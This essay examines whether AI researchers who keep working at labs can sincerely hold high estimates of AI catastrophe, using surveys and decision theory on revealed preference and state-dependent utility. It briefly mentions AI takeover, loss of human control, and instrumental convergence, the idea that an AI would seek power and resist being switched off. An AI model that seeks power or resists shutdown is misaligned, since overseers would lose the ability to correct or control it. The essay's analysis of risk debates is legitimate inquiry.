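# Do AI researchers' career choices reveal how likely they think catastrophe is?

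## The charge that AI researchers do not believe their own warnings

Some of the people who develop artificial intelligence think that it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Many of them estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, which the industry half-jokingly calls p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Estimates of 10 percent or more are common, and many of the people who give them work at companies that build the most powerful systems. Critics argue that anyone who really saw a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would stop, so those who continue either don't believe their own estimates or lack the will to act on them.

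The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), resigned and accused the leading AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and stayed in his job, then wrote that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI far more capable than any human to pursue the aims people want it to pursue. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly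 within a few years, and that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) dates the researchers' statements to 8 September.

### What the critics and defenders claim

The reactions contained several different claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

Some people took the warning for advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, as Axios noted, and a technology that might end the world sounds valuable to investors. Sean Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* lists several versions of the charge: that the warnings are meant to win regulation, promote the people giving them, or raise AI share prices. But people can believe a claim they also have a motive to make. A surgeon who earns money from an operation may well think the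 patient needs it. Goedecke also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the central figure in the AI safety movement, was publishing papers on the danger by 2008, before there were AI share prices to raise. That makes it implausible that anybody invented the worry for the listing. The history is weaker evidence about any single employee, who might have learned to talk the way colleagues do.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also suspects that somebody profits from the alarm, but her main complaint is that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that nobody has measured anything, that there is no agreed method, and that extinction, unlike plane crashes, has no track record from which to work out a rate. All of that may be right, but the charge that researchers do not mean what they say is about whether they believe their estimates, not whether the estimates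 are well founded. People can sincerely believe a hunch and act on it, for example by refusing to fly or turning down a business partner.

Goedecke's list also includes the plain form of this charge, that if you really believed the warnings, you would be bombing data centres instead of posting about them. In milder versions, a believer would resign. This reasoning relies on what economists call revealed preference, which means inferring what people want or believe from their choices instead of their statements. It needs a premise about what a believer would do, and the people who make the charge usually treat that premise as too obvious to defend.

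Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, takes the researchers at their word and is appalled. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), he describes employees of an American company announcing that they are building what they regard as a weapon of mass destruction, one they may well set off by accident. Newport doesn't share their fear, because he doubts that agents built around language models can become superintelligent on their own. He worries instead about a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few checks and run for days without supervision. He thinks the companies could drop these with almost no loss of revenue, and guesses that they persist out of a quasi-religious faith that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He is accusing the researchers of recklessness, which assumes that they believe their own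 warnings. He also writes that the employees declared they have no interest in stopping, but the two posts he quotes don't go that far. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Goedecke agrees with Newport that AI researchers really believe their warnings, and he thinks they have reasons for what they do, chiefly that somebody will build superintelligence anyway and that it matters who gets there first. He doesn't share their belief, and intuitively finds the extinction story too silly to believe, which gives some weight to his testimony that they are sincere. But he says in a footnote that he uses "AI researcher" as roughly a synonym for someone who thinks there is a chance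 that AI kills everyone. His claim is therefore about a particular intellectual community, which only partly overlaps with the field of AI research.

### Terms, and three possible verdicts

AI catastrophe here means that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. A person's credence in it, p, is how probable they think it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hubinger's statement implies that his p is above 0.1.

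The kind of work a researcher does also matters. Capabilities research, such as work on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of text, makes AI systems more powerful. Safety research aims to make systems controllable or well behaved. Critics tend to speak of people who "keep building it", which describes capabilities researchers better than it describes Hubinger, whose team works on alignment. However, the company he works for also builds the systems.

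Suppose a researcher states a high probability of catastrophe but keeps working on AI. The researcher may be insincere, stating a probability he or she does not believe. Another possibility is akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. An example is a smoker who is sure that cigarettes are killing him and thinks he ought to quit, but lights another. The third possibility is that the researcher believes the stated probability, has thought about what to do and is doing it.

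A researcher can be neither insincere nor weak-willed and still be acting wrongly. Someone who knowingly accepted a 10 percent risk to everyone else's life in return for a large salary would be sincere and show no weakness of will, but would be doing something monstrous. Newport's recklessness charge and Goedecke's defence both fall in this "neither" category. Newport and Goedecke disagree about whether such researchers should be doing this work, but agree that they mean what they say. The marketing theory is a charge of insincerity. People who argue that nobody who believed the warnings could carry on may mean insincerity or weakness of will, and they seldom say which.

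### What the number is a probability of

To judge whether people act in line with their p(doom), we have to know what it is a probability of. Public statements of p(doom) differ in the event they describe and in whatever period or conditions they specify. The table compares Hubinger's figure with one that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to Axios in 2025. It also includes four questions from the best-known survey of the field, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran in 2023 for the research group AI Impacts and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

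| Statement or question | Event | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | None stated | Above 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% |
| AI Impacts, general question | Future AI advances cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
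| AI Impacts, control question | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | None | None | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| AI Impacts, century question | The same outcome as in the general question | Next 100 years | None | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI Impacts, long-run question | "Extremely bad" impact, with extinction as the example | Long run | Machines that outperform humans at every task exist | Median 5%, mean 9% |

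The estimates differ first in the event they describe. Hubinger's is the narrowest in the table, since everyone has to die. Amodei's "really, really badly" could mean almost any terrible outcome. It covers at least as much as "doom", which Axios describes as a catch-all that runs from terrorists with AI-designed weapons to systems that escape human control. Amodei's 25 percent and Hubinger's 10 therefore don't show that Amodei is the more pessimistic of the two. Shendruk's table puts famous people's p(doom) in one column, as if they had answered the same question: Amodei at 10 to 25 percent, Elon Musk at 10 to 30, Yudkowsky above 95 and Sam Altman of OpenAI at "greater than zero".

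The period makes as much difference. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his claim as a chance of more than 10 percent that AI destroys humanity by 2030. A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036, so the restatement cuts the period by more than half. The slip may come from Coxon, whose resignation post spoke of "the end of the decade". If the risk ran at a constant rate, a 10 percent chance per decade would compound to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, over a century. A 5 percent chance over a century, the median answer to the century question, would come to about half a percent per decade, a twentieth of Hubinger's minimum. A constant rate is a crude model for a danger that depends on when somebody builds a certain kind of machine, and a researcher who expected all of the risk to fall within ten years could give the same figure for both periods. Still, a 5 percent answer on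 the survey and Hubinger's 10 percent may be much further apart than they look. The gap matters a good deal for a decision about one's own working life, because a danger in the next ten years would affect the researcher and the researcher's family, while much of a danger over the next hundred would affect people not yet born.

Conditions cause the worst confusion. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in the same week as the Hubinger controversy, wrote that *if* people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects a permanent loss of control, after which most people could die. That is a conditional claim. To turn it into a p, one has to multiply. Write B for the event that somebody builds superintelligence without adequate alignment in the period in question, and C for catastrophe. Then

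p = P(B) × P(C given B) + P(not B) × P(C given not B).

Suppose, for illustration, that someone sees a 20 percent chance that we go on as we are now (B), a 60 percent chance of catastrophe if we do, and a negligible chance of catastrophe by any other route. Their overall probability of catastrophe (p) is then 12 percent. They could truthfully tell one journalist "12 percent" and another "more likely than not, if we go on like this." Hubinger attached no condition to his figure, so the natural reading is that it already allows for regulation, pauses and any success his own field may have.

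A round 10 percent is also ambiguous. Inside a laboratory, according to Axios, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. This only partly excuses the people who use the number, because a credence of 0.1 ought to guide their choices in the same way whether it rests on a century of crash data or on a guess. But a figure that means "I can't rule it out" is less stable than an aviation engineer's estimate, and might double or halve after one conversation with a clever colleague. An observer who compares it with a ten-year career is therefore comparing a changeable estimate with a fairly fixed course of action.

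### The AI Impacts survey and its critics

The AI Impacts survey is the usual source for what the field thinks, since quotes from one or two people cannot show that. It is also the usual source for the claim that thousands of researchers think they may be helping to end the world.

In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15 percent) took part. For the long-run question, which almost everyone answered, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point and divided 100 percent among possible impacts from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person also received one of the other three questions in the table at random. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the general question, the most worried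 quarter of respondents put the chance at roughly 20 percent or more. On the long-run question, 38 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, as did between 41 and 51 percent on the other three. If all of these people are insincere or weak-willed, the charge applies to nearly half the field.

But the answers vary with the wording in ways that settled opinions should not. A catastrophe caused by failing to control advanced AI is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than AI catastrophe in general. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median of 10 percent and a mean of 19.4 percent, while the group asked the general question gave 5 and 16.2 percent. No individual contradicted himself, since nobody saw both questions, but the 2022 edition produced the same ordering, and with groups of this size a three-point gap in the means is hard to attribute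 to chance. Answers from the same people also differed. When respondents divided 100 percent among good and bad long-run impacts, they gave extremely bad ones 9 percent on average, but when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, they gave averages of 14 to 19 percent. Some of that difference could be genuine, because an AI short of high-level machine intelligence might also cause a disaster, but probably not all of it.

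Grace and colleagues report larger framing effects elsewhere. Respondents gave machines even odds of beating humans at every *task* by 2047, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two mean nearly the same thing. The paper also cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The very low estimates came from people who were first shown the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then asked to answer in the form "1 in X".

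Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes many of the criticisms of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. He particularly objected to having to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation and suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people eager to be heard. Other critics pointed to money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

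Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and her reply about who answers is strong. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents got $50. About 95 percent of those who answered a first question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was also 5 percent, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot be producing the headline figure. Dietterich's point about assuming high-level machine intelligence holds for the long-run question but not for the other three, which do not assume it.

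Grace concedes more on framing. She agrees that experts' forecasts are inconsistent across wordings, and that nobody knows how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction and how much to other terrible outcomes, some of which respondents wrote in by hand. But she doesn't accept that "5 percent" means "practically zero". She argues that someone whose real guess was one in a million would type 0 or 1, and that 5 is unlikely to mean almost nothing when so many other respondents typed 10 or 50. Her argument seems right, but it shows only that respondents meant an appreciable probability, not that they had the figure in mind before they took the survey.

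These results describe opinion in 2023, before three years of very rapid progress. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results only as coming soon. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the general question to the audience at a Harvard event and reports a median of around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. The paper attributes the gap to a self-selected audience, changed wording, answer boxes in place of free numbers, and the passage of time, so the result tells us little about how researchers' views have changed. In a newer poll of researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents had said that slower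 progress would make them most optimistic about the future and 38 percent had said faster, so opinion may have moved a long way. But the poll result doesn't show how likely researchers think catastrophe is, because a person could want a slowdown whether they put the probability at 0.01 or 0.5.

### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that asked a different question and got what looks like the opposite result. In the summer of 2024, the team wrote to 99,516 researchers who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77 percent of them from people at universities or research organisations. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories.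 Malicious use came first at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent.

The categories are narrow, so that figure leaves out some answers that belong with it. Worries about alignment and control made up another 4.0 percent and human disempowerment 1.0 percent. Coders could give an answer more than one label, so the three figures may overlap. The share whose greatest worry was AI catastrophe in the sense defined above is probably between 3 and 8 percent. In the whole sample, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits match or outweigh its risks.

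The two teams criticize each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as oracles, and that asking them for probabilities hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks are. Grace objects that the London survey had a response rate of 4 percent, that its report mentions no effort to reduce or measure the bias that arises when some kinds of people don't reply, that the team was not transparent about how it chose whom to survey, and that it apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6 percent. The two rates differ because 7.6 percent of the people contacted started the questionnaire, 5.3 percent finished it, and 4.3 percent were included in the analysis. For AI Impacts, 15 percent entered any answer and 14 percent reached the last question. AI Impacts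 has the better response rate, but neither survey's rate is high enough to rule out a skewed sample.

Even if both samples were perfect, the results would not conflict. If all 3,718 people had a p of exactly 0.05, the London survey could still have returned 3 percent, or zero, because each person could name only one worry and might choose deepfakes, which are already in circulation, over a 5 percent chance of something remote. The AI Impacts data show the same pattern within a single sample. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 86 percent of respondents said "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, while the sample's median for extinction or disempowerment was 5 to 10 percent. Karanam, one of the London team, wrote a summary titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and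 answered "Our survey suggests not". A question about people's single greatest worry cannot support that conclusion, and Karanam's own account treats the answers as perceptions of risk today, not as predictions.

A critic can still use the London result to support the charge. Anyone who ranked dangers by multiplying their likelihood by their severity should put a 5 percent chance of extinction at the top of almost any list. Few researchers seem to do so. Perhaps they don't rank their worries this way, as hardly anyone does. Some certainly think the risk is close to zero, like the respondent who named malicious use and added that rogue superintelligence was no worry at all. The most important possibility for the charge is that many of the people who would write "5 percent" on a form believe it so weakly that it doesn't affect what they worry about, let alone where they work.

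There is a fair amount of evidence that many researchers have not thought carefully about the probabilities they give. Grace's finding about people who had barely considered the subject helps defend her sample, but it also suggests that a researcher can produce a figure of 5 percent more or less on the spot. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that 78 percent of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek power and resist being switched off. That idea is one of the main arguments for expecting a catastrophe. Among the AI Impacts respondents, 54 percent called alignment a very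 important problem or one of the most important in the field, but as a group they did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

A career can contradict a probability estimate only if the person held that estimate when making career decisions. Suppose someone typed "10" in a 2023 survey, during fifteen minutes of questions that also covered laundry-folding robots and the automation of truck driving, and would have typed "2" if the page had mentioned lightning. That person did not lie, and did not act against their better judgement by going to work at the laboratory the next day, because they may never have considered what such a number would require of them. The survey figures are therefore a poor basis for accusing half the field of bad faith. Hubinger is a much better test, because he gave his number unprompted and under his own name, it concerns the problem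 he works on every day, and he specified the event and the decade.

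## Setting out the choice: why one career fits many credences

Critics who treat Evan Hubinger's job at Anthropic as evidence against his stated probability of catastrophe are inferring his beliefs from his actions. Economists and philosophers have studied such inferences for about a century and understand fairly well what they require, but a career provides very little of what is needed.

### Measuring preferences and beliefs by choices

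The economist Paul Samuelson laid the foundations of revealed preference theory in 1938. He wanted a theory of what shoppers buy that made no claims about what goes on in their heads. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, then on Samuelson's approach she prefers the one she bought, and if she is consistent she won't buy the other when she can afford both. An economist who watches her shop at many prices can check whether she is consistent and, if she is, work out her ranking of the baskets. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, associates Samuelson with the view that a preference simply is a disposition to choose one thing over another. Beliefs play no part in the shopping case because the shopper knows what is in both baskets, whereas someone choosing between two jobs in AI doesn't know what will come of either.

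In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had already shown how to infer a person's credence from a choice. He pictures himself at a crossroads, fairly sure which road is right, with a man across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is, the shorter the detour he will make to ask. Suppose he would lose an hour by taking the wrong road, and would spend up to 15 minutes going to ask but no more. Then his credence that he is wrong, multiplied by 60 minutes, must equal 15 minutes, so his credence that he is right is 0.75. The inference works because we know how much time he would lose by a mistake, and because a minute is worth the same to him whichever road is right.

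To measure any belief in this way, Ramsey needed a scale for how much people want things. He started from a proposition he called ethically neutral, meaning that the person doesn't care in itself whether it is true. That a coin will land heads is an example. Someone who would rather have a holiday than a bicycle, but doesn't mind which of them goes with heads and which with tails, has a credence of one half in heads. Gambles on the coin then show how far apart other outcomes lie in that person's estimation, and with the scale in hand an observer can work out other credences. Elliott sets out a simple version with a bet that pays $1 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise. If U stands for how much the person values something, then

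credence = (U(bet) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0)).

A person who places the bet two-thirds of the way from nothing to a dollar has a credence of two-thirds.

Ramsey knew that real bets measure belief only crudely. Some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet can itself change someone's opinion. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people who felt they knew a subject preferred betting on their own judgement to betting on an equally probable chance event, and paid a significant premium to do so. Their bets therefore reflected how competent they felt as well as what they believed. Rabinowicz and Eriksson examine the effect of the offer in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*. Whether people would accept a bet depends on the credence they would have once it was offered, which may differ from the credence they have now. A job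 offer can have the same effect, since a candidate who spends a day interviewing at a laboratory learns things about how it handles risk. Ramsey himself retreated somewhat in a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*. He stopped treating the numbers as a psychological measurement and treated them as a condition of consistency for people who maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

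The American statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together in 1954. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) summarises his system. An idealised rational person ranks acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Savage proved that if the ranking obeys certain postulates, it determines probabilities for the states and utilities for the consequences, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

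The theorem requires an enormous amount of data, because the person has to rank every conceivable assignment of consequences to states, including absurd ones, such as a comfortable retirement in a world where AI has killed everyone. Elliott notes that many critics have attacked this requirement. Another postulate requires that if someone would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, they keep that preference when the prize changes.

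A researcher, by contrast, makes perhaps a dozen career decisions, most of them between two or three offers. They know roughly what each job pays but not how it will affect the world. The value of a salary, a reputation or a pension also depends a good deal on whether anyone survives to benefit from it.

### When leaving is better than staying

A simple model shows how much an observer could still learn from the decision. Let p be a researcher's credence in AI catastrophe if they stay in the job. Leaving would cut that risk by a net share s, to p × (1 − s). This share depends partly on who would take over the work, and it is negative if the researcher's presence makes catastrophe less likely. Let L be the loss the researcher thinks a catastrophe would bring, and b the researcher's gain from the job over their next best option, both in dollars or their equivalent.

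Someone who stays faces an expected loss of p × L, and someone who leaves faces p × (1 − s) × L. Leaving therefore avoids an expected loss of p × s × L and costs b. It is the better choice when

p × s × L > b.

If s is positive, the credence at which the researcher would leave is

b / (s × L).

The model leaves out AI's possible benefits to the rest of the world, which would give anyone who expects them to be large another reason to stay.

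Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, do the same job at the same laboratory. The numbers here are illustrative. Each has a credence of 0.1 in catastrophe, thinks that leaving would cut the risk by one part in 100,000, and would give up $300,000 by going elsewhere. Ana cares only about her own life, which she values at $10 million. Ben puts the same value on each of the eight billion lives that a catastrophe would end.

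| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Lives that count | Her own | All eight billion |
| Loss (L) | $10 million | $80 quadrillion |
| Expected cost of staying | $10 | $80 billion, or 8,000 expected deaths |
| Gain from staying (b) | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Credence at which leaving becomes better | None | About 1 in 2.7 million |

If Ana left, her chance of dying would fall by one in a million. At $10 million a life, that is worth $10 to her, and she would give up $300,000 by leaving. The formula puts her threshold far above 1, the highest credence possible, so nothing she could believe about the danger would make her leave. An observer who sees her stay therefore learns nothing about her p, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 means she is sure that everyone will die.

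Ben's threshold is so low that his staying is very informative about his credence. Suppose the observer is right about his values and his view of s. If Ben chooses by the rule, his credence must be below 1 in 2.7 million, and he overstates it by a factor of more than 250,000 when he tells a journalist "10 percent". If he means what he tells the journalist, he is failing to do what he himself thinks best.

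Ben's resignation, on the other hand, would do little to confirm his figure, because he would leave at 10 percent, at 1 percent, or even at one in 100,000. Leaving would show that he puts the chance of catastrophe above a very low threshold, but it would not distinguish someone with Hubinger's number from someone who thinks catastrophe is a remote possibility.

### Why a choice cannot fix belief by itself

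Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several values of an unknown quantity. An observer can infer from the choice to stay only that p × s × L is no greater than b. A small credence with a large loss can give the same product as a large credence with a small loss, so the observer can put an upper limit on p only if they already know s, L and b.

We can also use the choice to infer L instead of the researcher's credence. If we take the researcher's 10 percent at face value and keep the illustrative figures for s and b, staying implies that L is at most $300 billion, the value of 30,000 lives at $10 million each. A critic who charges the researcher with insincerity concludes that they cannot believe in the danger. Cal Newport's charge of recklessness fits the same evidence, but it assumes that the researcher believes in the danger and doesn't care enough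 about strangers.

Other choices work the same way. Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes soldiers waiting for an attack. A soldier who expects defeat has a reason to run, because staying will get him killed for nothing. So does a soldier who expects victory whether or not he fights, because he could be killed without having affected the outcome. An officer who sees a soldier run can't tell which outcome he expected.

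Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, thinks revealed preference is so unclear a notion that economists should abandon it. Economists reasonably want testable theories, but Hausman thinks defenders of revealed preference have mistaken this for a demand to avoid all mention of unobservable states of mind. In his view, the mistake is especially plain when they apply the idea to game theory, where each player acts on beliefs about the others. The critics of AI researchers do mention states of mind, since they are arguing about what researchers believe. But they need to describe the researcher's desires in as much detail as the behaviour, and they usually just assume that the researcher wants what Ben wants.

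### How extinction changes what everything else is worth

An observer could learn much more about most of a researcher's beliefs by collecting a thousand decisions instead of one, or by offering the researcher carefully designed bets. These methods work much less well for belief in a catastrophe, because a catastrophe changes the value of whatever the researcher is choosing between. Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility.

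Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives an example close to the case of the AI researchers. A foreigner wants to know who will win an election in a remote country and consults a local expert. The expert expects one candidate to win, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that any winnings would mean nothing to her. She therefore won't pay a cent for a bet that he wins, and the foreigner, watching her bets, concludes that he has no chance.

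Baccelli develops the point with a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon (in Baccelli's telling), so his opinion of her chances is worth having, and a decision theorist tries to find it out by offering him bets. What the bets show depends on how her death would affect him. In three of Baccelli's versions Mr Smith privately thinks the chances are even:

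- If her death would make him more cautious about money, his bets contradict one another. With a $100 prize, he would rather bet on something he gives a 10 percent chance in the future where she lives than on her death, which he gives 50 percent. With a $9 prize he would rather bet on her death.
- If it would leave him devastated and indifferent to money, his bets obey all of Savage's postulates, and Savage's method assigns her death a probability of zero.
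- If he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, his bets again obey all the postulates, and the method makes her survival twice as likely as her death.

In the last two versions, the method produces a precise but wrong probability, and nothing in Mr Smith's behaviour would alert the observer to the error.

Ana resembles the devastated husband. The rule for leaving overvalued her $300,000 by treating it as worth the same in every future, including those in which she dies and can't use her savings. Suppose instead that nothing the job gives her has any value if catastrophe comes. She then collects b only with probability 1 − p, and her threshold for leaving becomes b / (b + s × L), or about 99.97 percent. At a credence of 90 percent, her expected gain from staying falls to $30,000, but the expected cost is still only $90, so she stays. She plans for the futures in which she survives,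 because her choice of employer makes little difference to her in the others. She therefore makes the same choice as a colleague who has never thought about extinction.

The economist Edi Karni has raised the general problem for decades. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that definitions of probability based on choice rely on a tacit convention that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world. Savage's axioms don't imply this convention, so the probabilities they yield need not represent what the person believes. Algebra that Baccelli credits to Karni shows how people with different credences can make the same choices. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a credence of 0.1, and another gives it 0.01 but cares eleven times as much about every gain and loss if catastrophe happens. Each person weighs a bet's outcomes by credence multiplied by value, so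 the weight on catastrophe relative to its absence is 0.1 to 0.9 for the first and 0.11 to 0.99 for the second. Both ratios equal 1 to 9, so the two would accept and refuse exactly the same bets.

The same trick works for any pair of credences strictly between 0 and 1. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler (1991) gave axioms within Savage's framework for preferences that vary with the event, and the resulting probabilities are not unique. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that even if a person has a definite credence and chooses exactly as Savage requires, nobody can test whether the probabilities Savage's model ascribes to them are the ones they hold. Baccelli finds that the only safe inference is that a person gives an event a probability above zero if their choices show that they care what they would get in that event.

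Savage answered Aumann that Mr Smith's consequences needed fuller descriptions, such as "$50 and my wife has died" or "$50 and my wife has lived" rather than just "$50". Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require Mr Smith to rank impossible acts, including one that delivers "$50 and my wife has lived" when the operation fails. Describing consequences this way also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists have good reason to think that people value money differently when they are ill.

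Karni and David Schmeidler found a better solution. They ask the person to rank hypothetical lotteries whose probabilities are all stated, such as one with a 30 percent chance of "$50 and she has died" and one with a 40 percent chance of "$20 and she has lived". Mr Smith's own opinion of the operation doesn't affect how he ranks these, so his rankings show only how much he values each outcome. The theorist can then divide those values out of his real bets to get his credence. This only partly works for the devastated husband. His rankings show that he ignores bets on her death because money would no longer matter to him, not because he thinks her death impossible, but the theorist still can't work out his credence.

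This solution has a drawback that Baccelli thinks any complete solution must share. Nobody can choose between having one set of beliefs and having another, so an observer can learn how a person ranks these lotteries only from what the person reports. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer AI researchers' beliefs only from what they do, because the inference requires asking them what they value and trusting their answers.

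Unlike Mr Smith, a researcher may also have some influence on the event. Baccelli borrows an example from the economist Jacques Drèze, in which an observer tries to learn how good an archer thinks he is. If the archer is offered $100 for missing, he can aim to miss. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli reports that, according to the current literature, such influence is what makes the problem solvable, since an observer can then see what people will give up to shift the odds. He disagrees, arguing that it can be solved even without influence. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019), he also argues that Savage's framework can still cover people who can affect the events they bet on. Learning about p from what AI researchers give up to lower the risk is difficult in practice, because the observer also has to know s, how far they think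 they are lowering it.

### Whether belief is anything more than behaviour

A critic could respond that researchers may have no hidden number in their heads, and that believing something to a certain degree may just mean being ready to act on it to that degree. On this view, someone who says "10 percent" but doesn't act on it doesn't believe 10 percent, whatever they feel when they say it.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek reply in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) by imagining a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2. He has no preferences, so he is indifferent between all bets. If such a monk is possible, a person can have credences that show up in none of their choices, and any definition of credence in terms of betting behaviour is wrong.

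Elliott offers what is probably the best defence of the behavioural view. He concedes that a person's actual preferences don't always settle what the person believes. The monk isn't needed to show this, he adds, because on the usual theories ordinary sets of preferences can also fit more than one set of beliefs. But a belief also affects what the person *would* do if they wanted different things. Elliott imagines a robot with one compartment for how it takes the world to be and another for how it would like the world to be. Different pairs of settings can produce the same behaviour. But an engineer could keep the belief compartment fixed, run the other through all its settings, and record what the robot did at each one. Elliott argues that different beliefs would almost certainly produce different records.

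Elliott's proposal fits the AI case well. Imagine that Ana has a twin who wants the same things but whose credence in catastrophe is 0.001. Both stay in their jobs. Suppose instead that both cared enough about the rest of humanity to put the loss at $1 trillion. With s and b unchanged, the threshold would be 0.03, so Ana would leave and her twin would stay. Their beliefs would therefore lead to different choices, but only in circumstances that never arise. Elliott is explaining what beliefs are, and he expressly sets aside how anyone could discover them by watching people choose. His defence therefore doesn't help a critic who has seen only the career someone actually had.

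Elliott also discusses the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that when several sets of beliefs fit a person's behaviour equally well, we should prefer the set that would be reasonable for someone with that person's life and evidence. If a researcher has spent years reading arguments that AI is dangerous and talking to colleagues who accept them, this principle favours treating the researcher's stated probability of catastrophe as roughly what they believe, unless their behaviour suggests otherwise.

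Strict behaviourism would undermine the accusation of insincerity. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe it as the view that beliefs and preferences are only constructs for redescribing what people do. They defend the opposite view, that beliefs and preferences are real in the way that electrons are. Beck, in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that philosophers' recent attempts to revive the behaviourist programme fail. The accusation requires Dietrich and List to be right, because to be insincere Ana must have one credence and announce another. If her credence were only a summary of her choices, and her choices fit every credence from zero to one, she would have no particular credence to misreport.

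### What a critic has to defend

The inference from a career to a credence can still succeed. But someone who argues that a researcher can't believe "10 percent" because she has stayed in her job is committed to several claims about her, each of which could be false:

- She cares about a great many people besides herself. On the illustrative figures, the catastrophe has to matter to her as much as the loss of more than 30,000 lives at $10 million each.
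- She thinks her leaving would lower the risk. The relevant s is her own estimate, even if it is mistaken. If she values all eight billion lives as Ben does, a share of one part in 27 billion would be enough. If she thinks the share is zero or negative, no credence would make her leave.
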